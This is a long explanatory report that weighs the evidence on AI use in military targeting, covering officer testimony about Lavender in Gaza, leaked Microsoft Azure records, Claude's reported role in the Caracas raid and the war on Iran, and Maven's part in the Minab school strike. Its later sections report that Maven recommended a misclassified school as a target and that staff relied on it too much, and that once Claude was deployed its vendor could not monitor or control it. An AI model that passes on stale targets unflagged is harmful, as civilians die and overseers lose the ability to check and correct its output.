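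The largest body of new testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that opened at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026. The title is Israeli military shorthand for collateral damage. CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) reports 24 witnesses from the military and intelligence services. In the Chinese magazine *Global People*, Xu (2026) summarises them as saying that software studies the calling patterns of known Hamas members and searches tens of thousands of monitored phones for similar ones, and that the army attacks the owners of matching phones at night.

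This closely matches the 2024 account, but the two are not fully independent, because Abraham worked on both and some of the six officers may also appear in the film. Including the seven people who spoke about the Gospel, the three projects had between 24 and 37 different witnesses. If many of the film's witnesses are new, it is much less likely that a few people invented or exaggerated the story. New witnesses are less helpful for ruling out errors that a single reporter might repeat, such as asking leading questions.

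The military rejected the testimonies within two days of the premiere. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, officials had still not seen the film several days later, so we can learn very little from that first rejection. The military gave a fuller, seven-point reply on 1 October, which Ben Kimon (2026) reproduces in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. In it, the military said that AI had never independently selected targets, and again called Lavender a database that helps analysts.

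The military also said that its binding directives had never given automatic approval for strikes that endangered a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative. This contradicts the accounts of A. and B. unless the limits they worked under came from orders outside those directives. Xu reports a source's claim that the army approved an operation expected to kill 500 civilians. The military said it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll close to that, and there is no obvious way to reconcile the two accounts.

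The military would probably deny such points whether or not they were true, and its record on other figures is mixed. Israeli military officials routinely disputed the Gaza Health Ministry's figures during the war, but in January 2026 they reportedly accepted that about 70,000 people had died in Gaza, according to Ben Daniel. When another investigation described a military intelligence database, the army confirmed that the database existed but disputed the figures, according to Common Dreams. Both cases are reasons to treat the military's denials with caution, but neither shows that B. is right about the 20 seconds.

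### How far can six officers speak for an army?

People who agree to talk to a reporter are not a random sample. Suppose 300 officers handled targets in the first weeks, and 30 of them made 20-second checks while the other 270 worked carefully. If only officers with a troubled conscience contacted the press, all six witnesses could come from the 30. Their matching accounts would show that the practice existed but not that it was typical.

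The problem is smaller when a witness describes an order. If the army told a whole unit that it could adopt Lavender's list without further checks, one truthful witness is enough to show what that unit was allowed to do. The 2024 account is therefore better evidence of the rules in certain units than of how thoroughly most officers worked.

The military's main criticism of the people interviewed in *NAZA* is that they were speculating about the later stages of the process, because intelligence staff usually know only the early stages, while operational bodies plan and approve strikes. This is a reasonable objection to an analyst who describes what a commander considered before approving a strike. It is less convincing against the 2024 officers, since A. and B. served in target operation rooms and another source said he had authorised strikes himself. The objection does apply to the source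 who worked with Lavender's training team. He could describe the data that went in, but his role did not put him in a position to know what commanders did with the results.

People who used the systems probably remember the general procedure better than dates and numbers. An officer is unlikely to forget that he checked only whether a target was a man, but he could easily misremember whether a limit changed after one week or three. "20 seconds" sounds like a rough estimate, because few people time their own work. The 2024 interviews took place within six months of the events. *NAZA* took nearly three years to film, so some of its witnesses may have spoken much later, after reading what others had told the press.

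Motives can distort testimony in either direction. B. said he agreed to talk partly because he thought the killing would help Hamas recruit and so endanger Israelis. Another officer was troubled by a strike that killed families after the target had moved elsewhere. People with such motives may emphasise the worst cases. But several admitted to acts that could expose them to prosecution or disgrace, such as authorising hundreds of strikes on homes, and people seldom invent such confessions.

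Blaming a machine can also make a confession easier. B. said that Lavender "did it coldly" and "that made it easier". An officer who describes himself as a rubber stamp may be telling the truth, but he is also shifting some of the responsibility for strikes he approved onto the software. A witness may therefore exaggerate the role of AI even when he is honest about the deaths.

The officers had mixed views of the army and the software. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another source defended accepting Lavender's errors for junior targets. All six agreed to some degree with the military's claim that Hamas operates among civilians. The outlet's own position is clearer from Ben Daniel's article, which *+972* published in November 2026 and which argues that Israel committed genocide and that AI supplied the means. An outlet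 with that view will attract some witnesses and put off others, so its summaries need more caution than the officers' own descriptions of their work.

### Testing an account without exposing the witness

A reporter usually first confirms that a source held the job he claims. The reporter can then interview sources separately and ask each how they know what they say. Small, unpublished details are especially useful, such as what appeared on the screen when an officer rejected a target. If two officers who have never met describe the same screen, they are probably describing something real. The reporter also has to ask questions without suggesting the answers, as Azmat Khan did with survivors of American air strikes.

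The article shows some of Abraham's checks. Five people in Unit 8200 confirmed that its commander had written the book about target machines under a pen name. Abraham obtained footage and slides from the 2023 lecture, put the claims to the military and printed its denials. He also found survivors of some strikes the officers described. One resident of the Al-Bureij refugee camp estimated that the attack on Nofal there destroyed 16 to 18 houses, and recalled about 50 bodies on the first day.

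But the strikes he could corroborate this way targeted senior commanders. The army had pursued such people individually long before Lavender, and none of the officers said that the software had picked Nofal. The article gives no names or addresses for the junior targets, whom Lavender supposedly picked. The survivors therefore confirm that the officers knew about real strikes and real civilian deaths, but not that those strikes involved Lavender.

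Anonymity makes it harder for readers to check the claims themselves. The letters A. to E. show when the same officer speaks twice, but many of the most striking statements are attributed to "one source" or "another source". The man who added 1,200 names to the tracking system could be the same person as the man who authorised hundreds of strikes, and either could be among the five with letters. Labelling all six consistently would have helped readers count the witnesses behind each claim without revealing who they were.

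The reaction to *NAZA* shows why sources insist on protection. The film-makers interviewed people on rooftops at night, hid their faces in darkness and altered their voices. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Israel's domestic security service asked the military whether it had opened an investigation, and that the chief of staff promised to examine legal action against those involved in the film. Crowds gathered outside the Szor family's home. Al-Monitor's *Gaza documentary sparks political storm in Israel* (2026) describes a mural of the two directors with the word "TRAITORS" across their faces and red targets beside them. A serving officer, if identified, could expect at least as much trouble as the directors, who had put their names to the film.

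The details that would best test an officer's story are also the most likely to expose him. If he gives the date and address of a strike, a casualty recorder can look for the house and the names of the dead, but the military can also look up who handled the file. A reporter can protect him by leaving out the address, but outsiders then can't reach level 5. The officer could instead give the address in confidence to a UN commission or a court, which could compare it with casualty records before publishing anything, though he would then have to trust a second institution with his identity.

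## What do leaked documents, contracts and company statements show?

An officer may misremember a program's numbers, and giving dates may put him at risk. Invoices and contracts are less prone to memory errors because they were written at the time, usually for accountants. But they mostly record what an army bought, and seldom how its staff used it.

GIJN distinguishes the chain of command, which authorises an attack, from the chain of systems, which makes it technically possible. The chain of command produces orders, legal opinions and the strike file, nearly all of which are secret. The companies in the chain of systems have to bid, invoice, import and recruit, so they leave far more evidence for outsiders to find.

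### From tender to use

Reporters can begin with public procurement databases, such as USAspending in the United States or Tenders Electronic Daily in the European Union. Suppose the air force in the garage case bought its targeting program from a company. The table shows what each kind of record might add.

| Record | What it might show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | The air force wanted software that proposes buildings as targets | Whether it bought any |
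| Framework contract | It agreed terms and a maximum price with a vendor | Whether it ordered anything under those terms |
| Delivery order or invoice | It paid for 40 licences at one headquarters | Whether staff used them |
| Customs record | The vendor shipped servers to an air force data centre | What software the servers ran |
| Job advertisement | The vendor wanted an engineer to support the program at that headquarters | Whether it had won the work or only hoped to |
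| Patent | The vendor had a method for ranking buildings | Whether the product uses that method |
| Court filing | One side's account of the contract, if the two fall out | The other side's account, and anything the court sealed |
| Reply to a freedom-of-information request | Training slides, or at least the number of pages the agency withheld | The contents of those pages |

News coverage usually focuses on the framework contract because it involves the largest sum, as with Palantir's $480 million contract for a Maven prototype. GIJN advises reporters to look beyond it to later cloud-service addenda, maintenance agreements and consultancy contracts, which often contain the operational detail. In the garage case, the order for 40 licences would be more useful to an investigator than the framework contract because it names a headquarters.

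Relying on a tender can also mislead investigators about who the suppliers are. In 2021 Israel invited bids for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion programme to move government and security data to commercial cloud servers. Amazon and Google won. Microsoft lost, but the defence ministry kept buying from it separately, so an investigator who looked only at the tender would have wrongly ruled it out. Intermediaries cause similar confusion. The Israeli army got OpenAI's GPT-4 model through Microsoft, so OpenAI could truthfully tell reporters that it had no partnership with the army.

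Forensic analysis of infected phones proved that the spyware Pegasus had been used on journalists and activists. Targeting software leaves no comparable evidence on its victims' phones, so reporters usually need a leak to show more than that it was bought.

### Sales records from the war in Gaza

In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* described commercial records from Israel's defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Dozens of army units had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which rents out storage, computing power and AI tools. Translation made up about half of the AI services the ministry used in an average month of the war's first year, and GPT-4 made up about a quarter. The army's use of these services in March 2024 was 64 times higher than in the month before the war.

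A month later, the Associated Press published its own investigation, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), which put the rise by March 2024 at nearly 200 times. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the AP seems to have used a different starting point, close to the attack of 7 October 2023, and may have counted different services.

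Neither figure gives an absolute amount. A 64-fold rise could be from 1,000 translated pages a month to 64,000, or from a million to 64 million. A low starting point can also exaggerate growth. The army's use of GPT-4 rose 20-fold after the war began, but the army had only started buying the model in August 2023, so the baseline is two months when staff were probably still trying it out.

The ministry paid Microsoft $10 million for 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024. That works out to about $530 an hour and roughly 13 full-time engineers, whose work was spread across many units.

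The buyers' names suggest what some of the services were for. One buyer was the air force's Ofek unit, which manages databases of potential targets for air strikes. But the army's legal corps also bought Azure services, and a unit that handles targets also has ordinary office work. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. This makes intelligence or combat use more likely, but the documents do not specify how any unit used the tools.

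To fill that gap, the AP interviewed six current and former members of the army and 14 current and former employees of technology companies for *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, which DT Next reprinted. An intelligence officer said the army used Azure to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, which staff could check against the army's own targeting systems. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, though Mednick and colleagues do not report whose software produced the translations.

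The documents are strong evidence that the army acquired these tools and that somebody ran them heavily during the war, which puts the evidence at level 3 on the seven-level scale. The officers' accounts raise it to level 4, which is use in the campaign.

### The calls stored in the Netherlands

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972* and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls onto Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their reporting drew on leaked Microsoft files and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. *+972*'s *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* traces the project to a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The unit's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of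 suspects. Microsoft's engineers helped build a separate area within Azure where the unit could store the calls of millions of people.

The leaked files suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which the reporters compared to about 200 million hours of audio. That is about 58 megabytes an hour, twice what an ordinary digital phone line carries, so the same space could hold about 400 million hours of phone-quality audio. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the data was calls, because other army units also used Azure and the files do not separate Unit 8200's share.

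The evidence connecting the calls to air strikes is testimony from three Israeli intelligence sources, who said the unit's stored material had helped to plan lethal strikes in Gaza. The article does not identify any of those strikes, so this evidence also reaches only level 4.

### Is a leak genuine?

Reporters who receive a leaked file can first look at its metadata, such as the author's name, the date of creation and the software that made it. Metadata that fits the file's claimed origin proves little because anyone can edit it. A mismatch is more informative, but it doesn't prove the file is fake, since saving a new copy can change the date. Sources may also strip the metadata to protect themselves.

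The next step is to compare the contents with facts from other sources. *+972* compared the January records with a lecture by Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who runs the army's central computing unit. She had said that commercial cloud services gave the army "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, while the Azure, Google and Amazon logos appeared behind her. The lecture is good evidence that the army used such services in the war, but weaker evidence that the documents are genuine, because she gave it months before *+972* published and a forger could have written the documents to fit.

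It is much harder to fake a leak that matches information still secret when the leak appeared. The *Guardian* reported the storage in the Netherlands in August. In September, Microsoft's president said the company's review had found evidence of it in Microsoft's own records (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

Reporters can also check a document by asking the people who sent or received it. In reply to the August investigation, Microsoft confirmed the 2021 meeting but said that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes, and it denied that its leaders had supported a surveillance project. Microsoft disputed what the meeting was about, but in the reply that *+972* printed it did not call the documents forgeries, as it probably would have if it had believed they were forged.

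After publication, the army's spokesperson said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data. Microsoft had already acknowledged selling cloud services to the defence ministry, and seven weeks later it cut some of them off. On a plain reading, Microsoft's records contradict the army's statement, though the army could argue that renting storage from a company is not "working with" it.

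A genuine document can still be wrong. Microsoft estimated in internal papers that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, and the unit reportedly told the company that it intended to move up to 70 per cent of its data to Azure. Both figures describe what people planned or hoped would happen, and sales teams have reasons to make optimistic forecasts.

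### What Microsoft could see

After interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents for its first review, Microsoft (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It said in the same statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry does on other companies' clouds.

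These limits make the finding weak evidence that no harm occurred. If the army had used Microsoft's translation software on its own servers to choose targets, the review would probably have missed it. Some of Microsoft's engineers worked closely with army units, so the interviews could have revealed this use, but only if those engineers knew about it and were free to say so.

After the August investigation, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Smith told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. Smith did not name the unit, but the *Guardian*'s sources identified it as Unit 8200.

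Even then, Microsoft had not looked at the stored data. The reviewers examined the company's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Smith said the *Guardian*'s outside sources had "information we could not access" because of Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft had promised not to look at customers' data in its own data centres, and it had no view into the army's own servers. A court might be able to overrule that promise, but Microsoft would still have no record of what the army did on its own servers.

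By then the recordings had probably been moved. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the *Guardian*'s report, cites sources saying that Unit 8200 moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. In an AP report carried by SecurityWeek, an Israeli security official said Microsoft's decision would not harm the army's operations. The official had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the reported move makes the statement believable.

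Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), left the findings unchanged and confirmed that neither the company nor its lawyers had examined the ministry's content. Microsoft had invited the ministry to show that its use complied with the terms of service, but the summary does not report the ministry's answer. Microsoft also promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts.

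Microsoft also promised to re-examine how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. This may be important because a clearance can forbid an engineer in Israel from telling headquarters what a customer is doing. An intelligence source told *+972* that executives at the Israeli subsidiary had clearer indications of what the audio files were. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the Israeli business newspaper *Globes* reported that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. A company's statement that it was unaware of something may therefore not apply to all of its employees.

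Microsoft has still disclosed more than its competitors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, asked Google and Amazon similar questions. EFF reports that neither gave a substantive answer and that Amazon did not acknowledge the request. If the recordings did move to Amazon, they went to a company that has disclosed less than Microsoft.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

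In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. On 13 February the *Wall Street Journal*, citing "people familiar with the matter", reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation, through the company's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond to its questions (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

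Many outlets repeated the claim, but their source was the *Journal*'s article. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) adds that the mission reportedly included AI-enabled targeting that helped to bomb several sites in the city. This does not show that Claude picked the sites. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* notes that it was not clear how the military had used the model. It could have ranked targets, for example, or summarised Venezuelan newspapers.

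*US Military Used Anthropic’s AI Model Claude in Venezuela Raid, Report Says* (Christou, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to say whether the military had used Claude, but said that any use had to comply with the company's policies. This statement doesn't establish whether any use did comply. The news site Axios reported that Anthropic had contacted Palantir with concerns about Claude's part in the Venezuela raid, according to *The Cost of Conscience* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). Anthropic told Reuters (2026) that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. These accounts can both be true, since Anthropic could have raised concerns with Palantir without discussing the raid with the Pentagon.

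If the *Journal*'s sources are right that Claude was used in this particular operation, the case reaches level 5 for the raid as a whole, but only level 4 for any single bomb that fell on Caracas. The public evidence for either level is one newspaper's unnamed sources, so it would probably count as "weak" under the grades Airwars applies to civilian harm.

More of the evidence on Claude became public because Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

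Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March, describes Claude as "reportedly" the only frontier AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems and says the Pentagon was "reportedly using Claude—to this day—in its most important military missions". The word "reportedly" suggests that Anthropic's lawyers were repeating what others had said, perhaps in the same press stories that the filing seems to confirm. The filing therefore may not be the vendor's own confirmation that the military was using Claude in Iran.

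Hegseth's order is better evidence, but only that Anthropic's systems were deployed. It required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, which would make little sense if the Pentagon had not been relying on them. The order came from Anthropic's opponent in the lawsuit, so it was not shaped by what the company wanted to prove.

The officials Klare quotes on Iran spoke about AI in general or about the Maven Smart System. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described choosing a target and a way to attack it within Maven. Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, and the *Guardian* reported that the military used it in the strikes. This is good evidence for level 3 and reasonable evidence for level 4, but it doesn't establish level 5, because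 an officer can plan an attack in Maven without using Claude.

Anthropic may not know the answer either. It told a federal appeals court in a filing on 22 April that it had no visibility into Claude, no technical control over it and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). According to AIChief's account of a declaration for the company, Anthropic also cannot monitor what government users type, and only the Pentagon can approve and install a new version.

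These statements helped Anthropic. WJXT's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disprove the charge that it was a risk to national security, and a company that cannot reach its model cannot sabotage it. A vendor that cannot see how its model is used is also harder to blame for what the military does with it. But Anthropic made the claim to a court, against an opponent that runs the classified networks and could have pointed out a falsehood. The claim also fits Axios' earlier report, since a company that could read the military's prompts would have had less need to ask Palantir about the raid.

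If the claim is accurate, a court order to Anthropic would produce contracts, emails and test results, but no prompts or answers from the war. If anyone kept the prompts and answers, the Pentagon would have them, and Palantir might have some. Anthropic also cannot check for itself whether the Pentagon observes the company's ban on autonomous warfare.

### From a monthly bill to a single strike

The leaked Azure figures are monthly totals for services, so they can show that the army's translation bill rose, but not which messages it translated or whose house those messages led it to.

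More detailed records would not necessarily solve this. If a leaked log showed that an Israeli targeting unit had used GPT-4 ten minutes before a bomb hit a house, the timing would be almost no evidence that the two were connected. In the first five weeks of the war, the army attacked about 430 targets a day, or one every three or four minutes on average, so a strike would have followed almost any use of the model within ten minutes. A similar log would be more useful for the raid on Caracas, because that was a single operation on a known date. If the command that planned it had used Claude far more than usual in the hours beforehand, coincidence would be a less likely explanation.

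The strike file could link a program to a particular house, but a vendor would rarely have a copy because it belongs to the chain of command.

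## Can a single strike be tied to an AI system?

Militaries keep their strike files internal, so an outsider can usually tie an AI system to a single strike only if someone who knows what is in the file talks. After a night of American strikes in Iraq in 2024, an official spoke on the record about the strikes collectively. Software's role in a 2019 attack on a vehicle in Syria became public years later, in a book. After a missile hit an Iranian school in 2026, people involved in an internal inquiry described its findings to reporters.

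### A parked car in al-Qaim

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died on the night in February 2024 when American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. They were responding to a drone attack that had killed three American troops in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, a Central Command official, said that computer vision had helped to identify targets. According to Airwars, this was the first time an American official had publicly connected AI with individual strikes.

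The missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. Al-Rawi had come out of his house after hearing noise overhead and was standing beside the car. His family spent two days gathering his remains.

The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) describes how the military came to acknowledge al-Rawi's death. In late 2024 the military reported that the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. In July 2025 the Pentagon confirmed the death of one man and said that officials had contacted his family. Airwars found the family online and obtained a two-line letter of condolence, which names al-Rawi but gives no details of the strike.

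The investigators could therefore show that an American strike had killed a civilian on a night when AI was helping to find targets, but not that AI had helped to find this target. It is unclear from Moore's words how many of the 85 targets the software found, or whether it found any that analysts had not already listed. The car might have become a target because a program detected it in an image, or because analysts had followed its owner for weeks.

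Central Command first said it saw no indication that AI was used, then said it had "no way of knowing". It also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of civilian harm. Somebody must have found the paperwork for this strike to check the vetting, so the command probably has a file that records what the analysts did but not which software they relied on. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, drew a similar conclusion and told The Independent that the command was not keeping records that would let it trace the intelligence behind a target. It's also possible that such records exist but the spokesperson could not see them.

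American officials have told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in some conditions, and Airwars notes that western Iraq has the kind of desert terrain that can lower it. That would matter a great deal if Maven had flagged the car, but nobody outside the military knows whether it did, so the question mark in Airwars's headline seems right. The case remains at level 4 (use in a campaign) on the seven-level scale, and level 5 (use in a particular strike) is only a possibility.

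### The vehicle at Barisha

In Syria the evidence about the victims came first. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) retells an interview that a survivor of an October 2019 attack, Barakat, gave to the American broadcaster NPR within weeks. Barakat, a father of five, had finished work at an olive press, and two friends were driving him home. About 300 metres away, American special forces were raiding Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound. Helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm.

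By the end of 2019 the public knew the place, the date, the attacker and the names of the dead, which is as much as casualty recorders can usually hope for. None of this suggested that AI was involved. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book about the project.

The book's claim that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed is plausible, because most American surveillance was aimed at the compound and software that scans every feed might well notice a vehicle on a nearby road. The claim moved the case from no evidence of AI straight to level 6, an effect on the outcome. Such a jump is unusual because most accounts of military AI leave out what staff would have done without it.

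The claim rests on a single source and assumes that the vehicle in the book was Barakat's. The match in time and place makes that likely. But if the helicopters also fired on another vehicle that night, someone would have to show which vehicle Maven had detected.

### Identifying the missile at Minab

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Saturday is a school day there. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes teachers calling parents to collect their children after bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m.

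The strike probably came between 10:30 and 12:00. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows the site undamaged, and videos of the smoke were circulating by noon. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but a father told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*) that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit.

Journalists could not visit the town, and Iran had shut down the internet, so they worked from images. On 8 March an Iranian news agency uploaded a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that Bellingcat geolocated the video and that munitions experts found photographed fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use that missile.

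The video shows a hit on the base, not on the school, which left some doubt that satellite images later reduced. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. The number of missiles that hit the school is less clear. Just Security counts three, a later United Nations finding gives two, and the AP could not verify any number.

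President Trump had blamed Iran, saying its munitions were inaccurate. That explanation became very hard to believe once the weapon was identified as a Tomahawk. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that its operators set before launch, so a direct hit also suggested that somebody had entered the school's position as a target.

Older satellite images showed how that could have happened. According to The New York Times (2026), the building was originally part of the naval base, but between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between them. Later images show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls where watchtowers had once stood. The Post's analysis dates the dividing wall to 2015. Reuters also found an archived copy of the school's website.

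This evidence showed that the building was recognisably a school and that the United States had probably attacked it. It did not show whether AI was involved, because the same old record would have led either an analyst or a program to select that building.

### The first accounts from inside, March 2026

Reuters reported on 5 March that an internal military investigation had found American forces likely responsible. Six days later, people briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, and still listed the school building as a military target. Two sources gave Reuters (2026) a similar account the same day.

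The Washington Post's sources were less sure what the military had thought the building was. One said officials had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, but didn't know whether the military had confused the two. Still, several people told the Post that the building was on an American target list, so the missile had probably hit its intended target rather than been aimed at the base and missed.

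Investigators had also considered AI. Officials told The New York Times that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably an ordinary human mistake. Their statement concerns the cause of the error, which is a question for level 6 or above. It does not settle level 5, because a program can pass on a mistake that a person made years earlier.

The Post reported that Maven had suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance while the military was planning the campaign. Together with Central Command's public statement that it was using advanced AI tools, this was enough for level 4, but it did not connect Maven to the school. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming a connection, because the United States had been listing targets in Iran for decades and had probably already listed the site. Planners had also added hundreds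 of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

The military then opened a formal investigation. An official told NPR it would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Common Dreams.

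On 18 March the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which cited former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They said the compound would have been on a list that analysts had built over many years. Reviewers without older images for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the listing. According to the article, AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, whereas a naval base does not move.

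Much of this was inference from how the military normally works. The compound "would have been" a deliberate target and was "likely" on the list. Albergotti acknowledged that nobody could say whether reviewers had asked for a computer comparison of satellite images, and he described Maven as able to suggest targets. He still concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong.

His sources gave good reasons to doubt that AI had created the error, but much weaker reasons to think that it had no part in the strike. If analysts let a record go out of date and software then put that record on the list for the first day, both the analysts and the software contributed. The evidence for AI's involvement was at level 4, as it had been a week earlier, but a reader of the headline might have thought the question was settled.

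### The note and the warnings

A later *Los Angeles Times* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

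A U.S. official gave the AP a similar account more than 120 days after the strike. One person in the military had noticed the school, but the information had not spread. Software that took its targets from the official database would have inherited the wrong label. The note makes that explanation more plausible, but it is not evidence that AI was used.

A further check could have caught the mistake. The Decoder describes an optional procedure called target vetting, in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target.

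On 7 July CNN reported that senior commanders had known the data was old. Its three sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had shown staff alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, but commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency". Two of the sources told CNN that this had contributed directly to the strike, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

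This undermined the idea that the commanders had trusted data they believed to be current. It also matters legally, because Just Security had argued in the spring that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible unless somebody had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified. A warning that records are old is less specific, but it would have given them a reason to check again.

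In CNN's account, officers overrode the software's alerts, whereas people often worry that officers defer to machines. The alerts may not have involved AI at all, since a program can identify an old record from its date alone. They therefore did not change how strong a claim could be made about AI's role.

Cohen also found that the DIA had not carried out the detailed assessment that almost always follows a noteworthy strike, because nobody had ordered it by early July. One official said the formal inquiry was meant to replace that assessment. Without it, there was one fewer official document that might later have helped to settle the matter.

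### Bloomberg's report on Maven

In September Bloomberg reported accounts from people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the main points. According to these accounts, military records still described the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the Maven Smart System then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. The accounts also say that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that Maven reduced the time needed to work on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier wars to minutes.

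This was the first public account to reach level 5 for the Minab strike. It contradicted the impression from March that AI had nothing to do with the strike, but it didn't necessarily contradict the officials who spoke then, who had said that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg's sources could agree that the error began in an old record and still say that staff missed it because they relied too much on Maven.

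*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not published a finding that blames AI, and Bloomberg's sources listed AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike.

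It's hard to reconcile Maven's lack of a warning with the alerts that CNN described. The alerts may have been in a different program, or they may have warned about the age of the records in general without marking this site. If staff saw an alert about Minab and ignored it, the main failure was theirs. If they assumed that Maven would warn them and it had no such function, they misunderstood the software, and whoever trained them or sold the software may share the blame. The public accounts don't show which of these happened.

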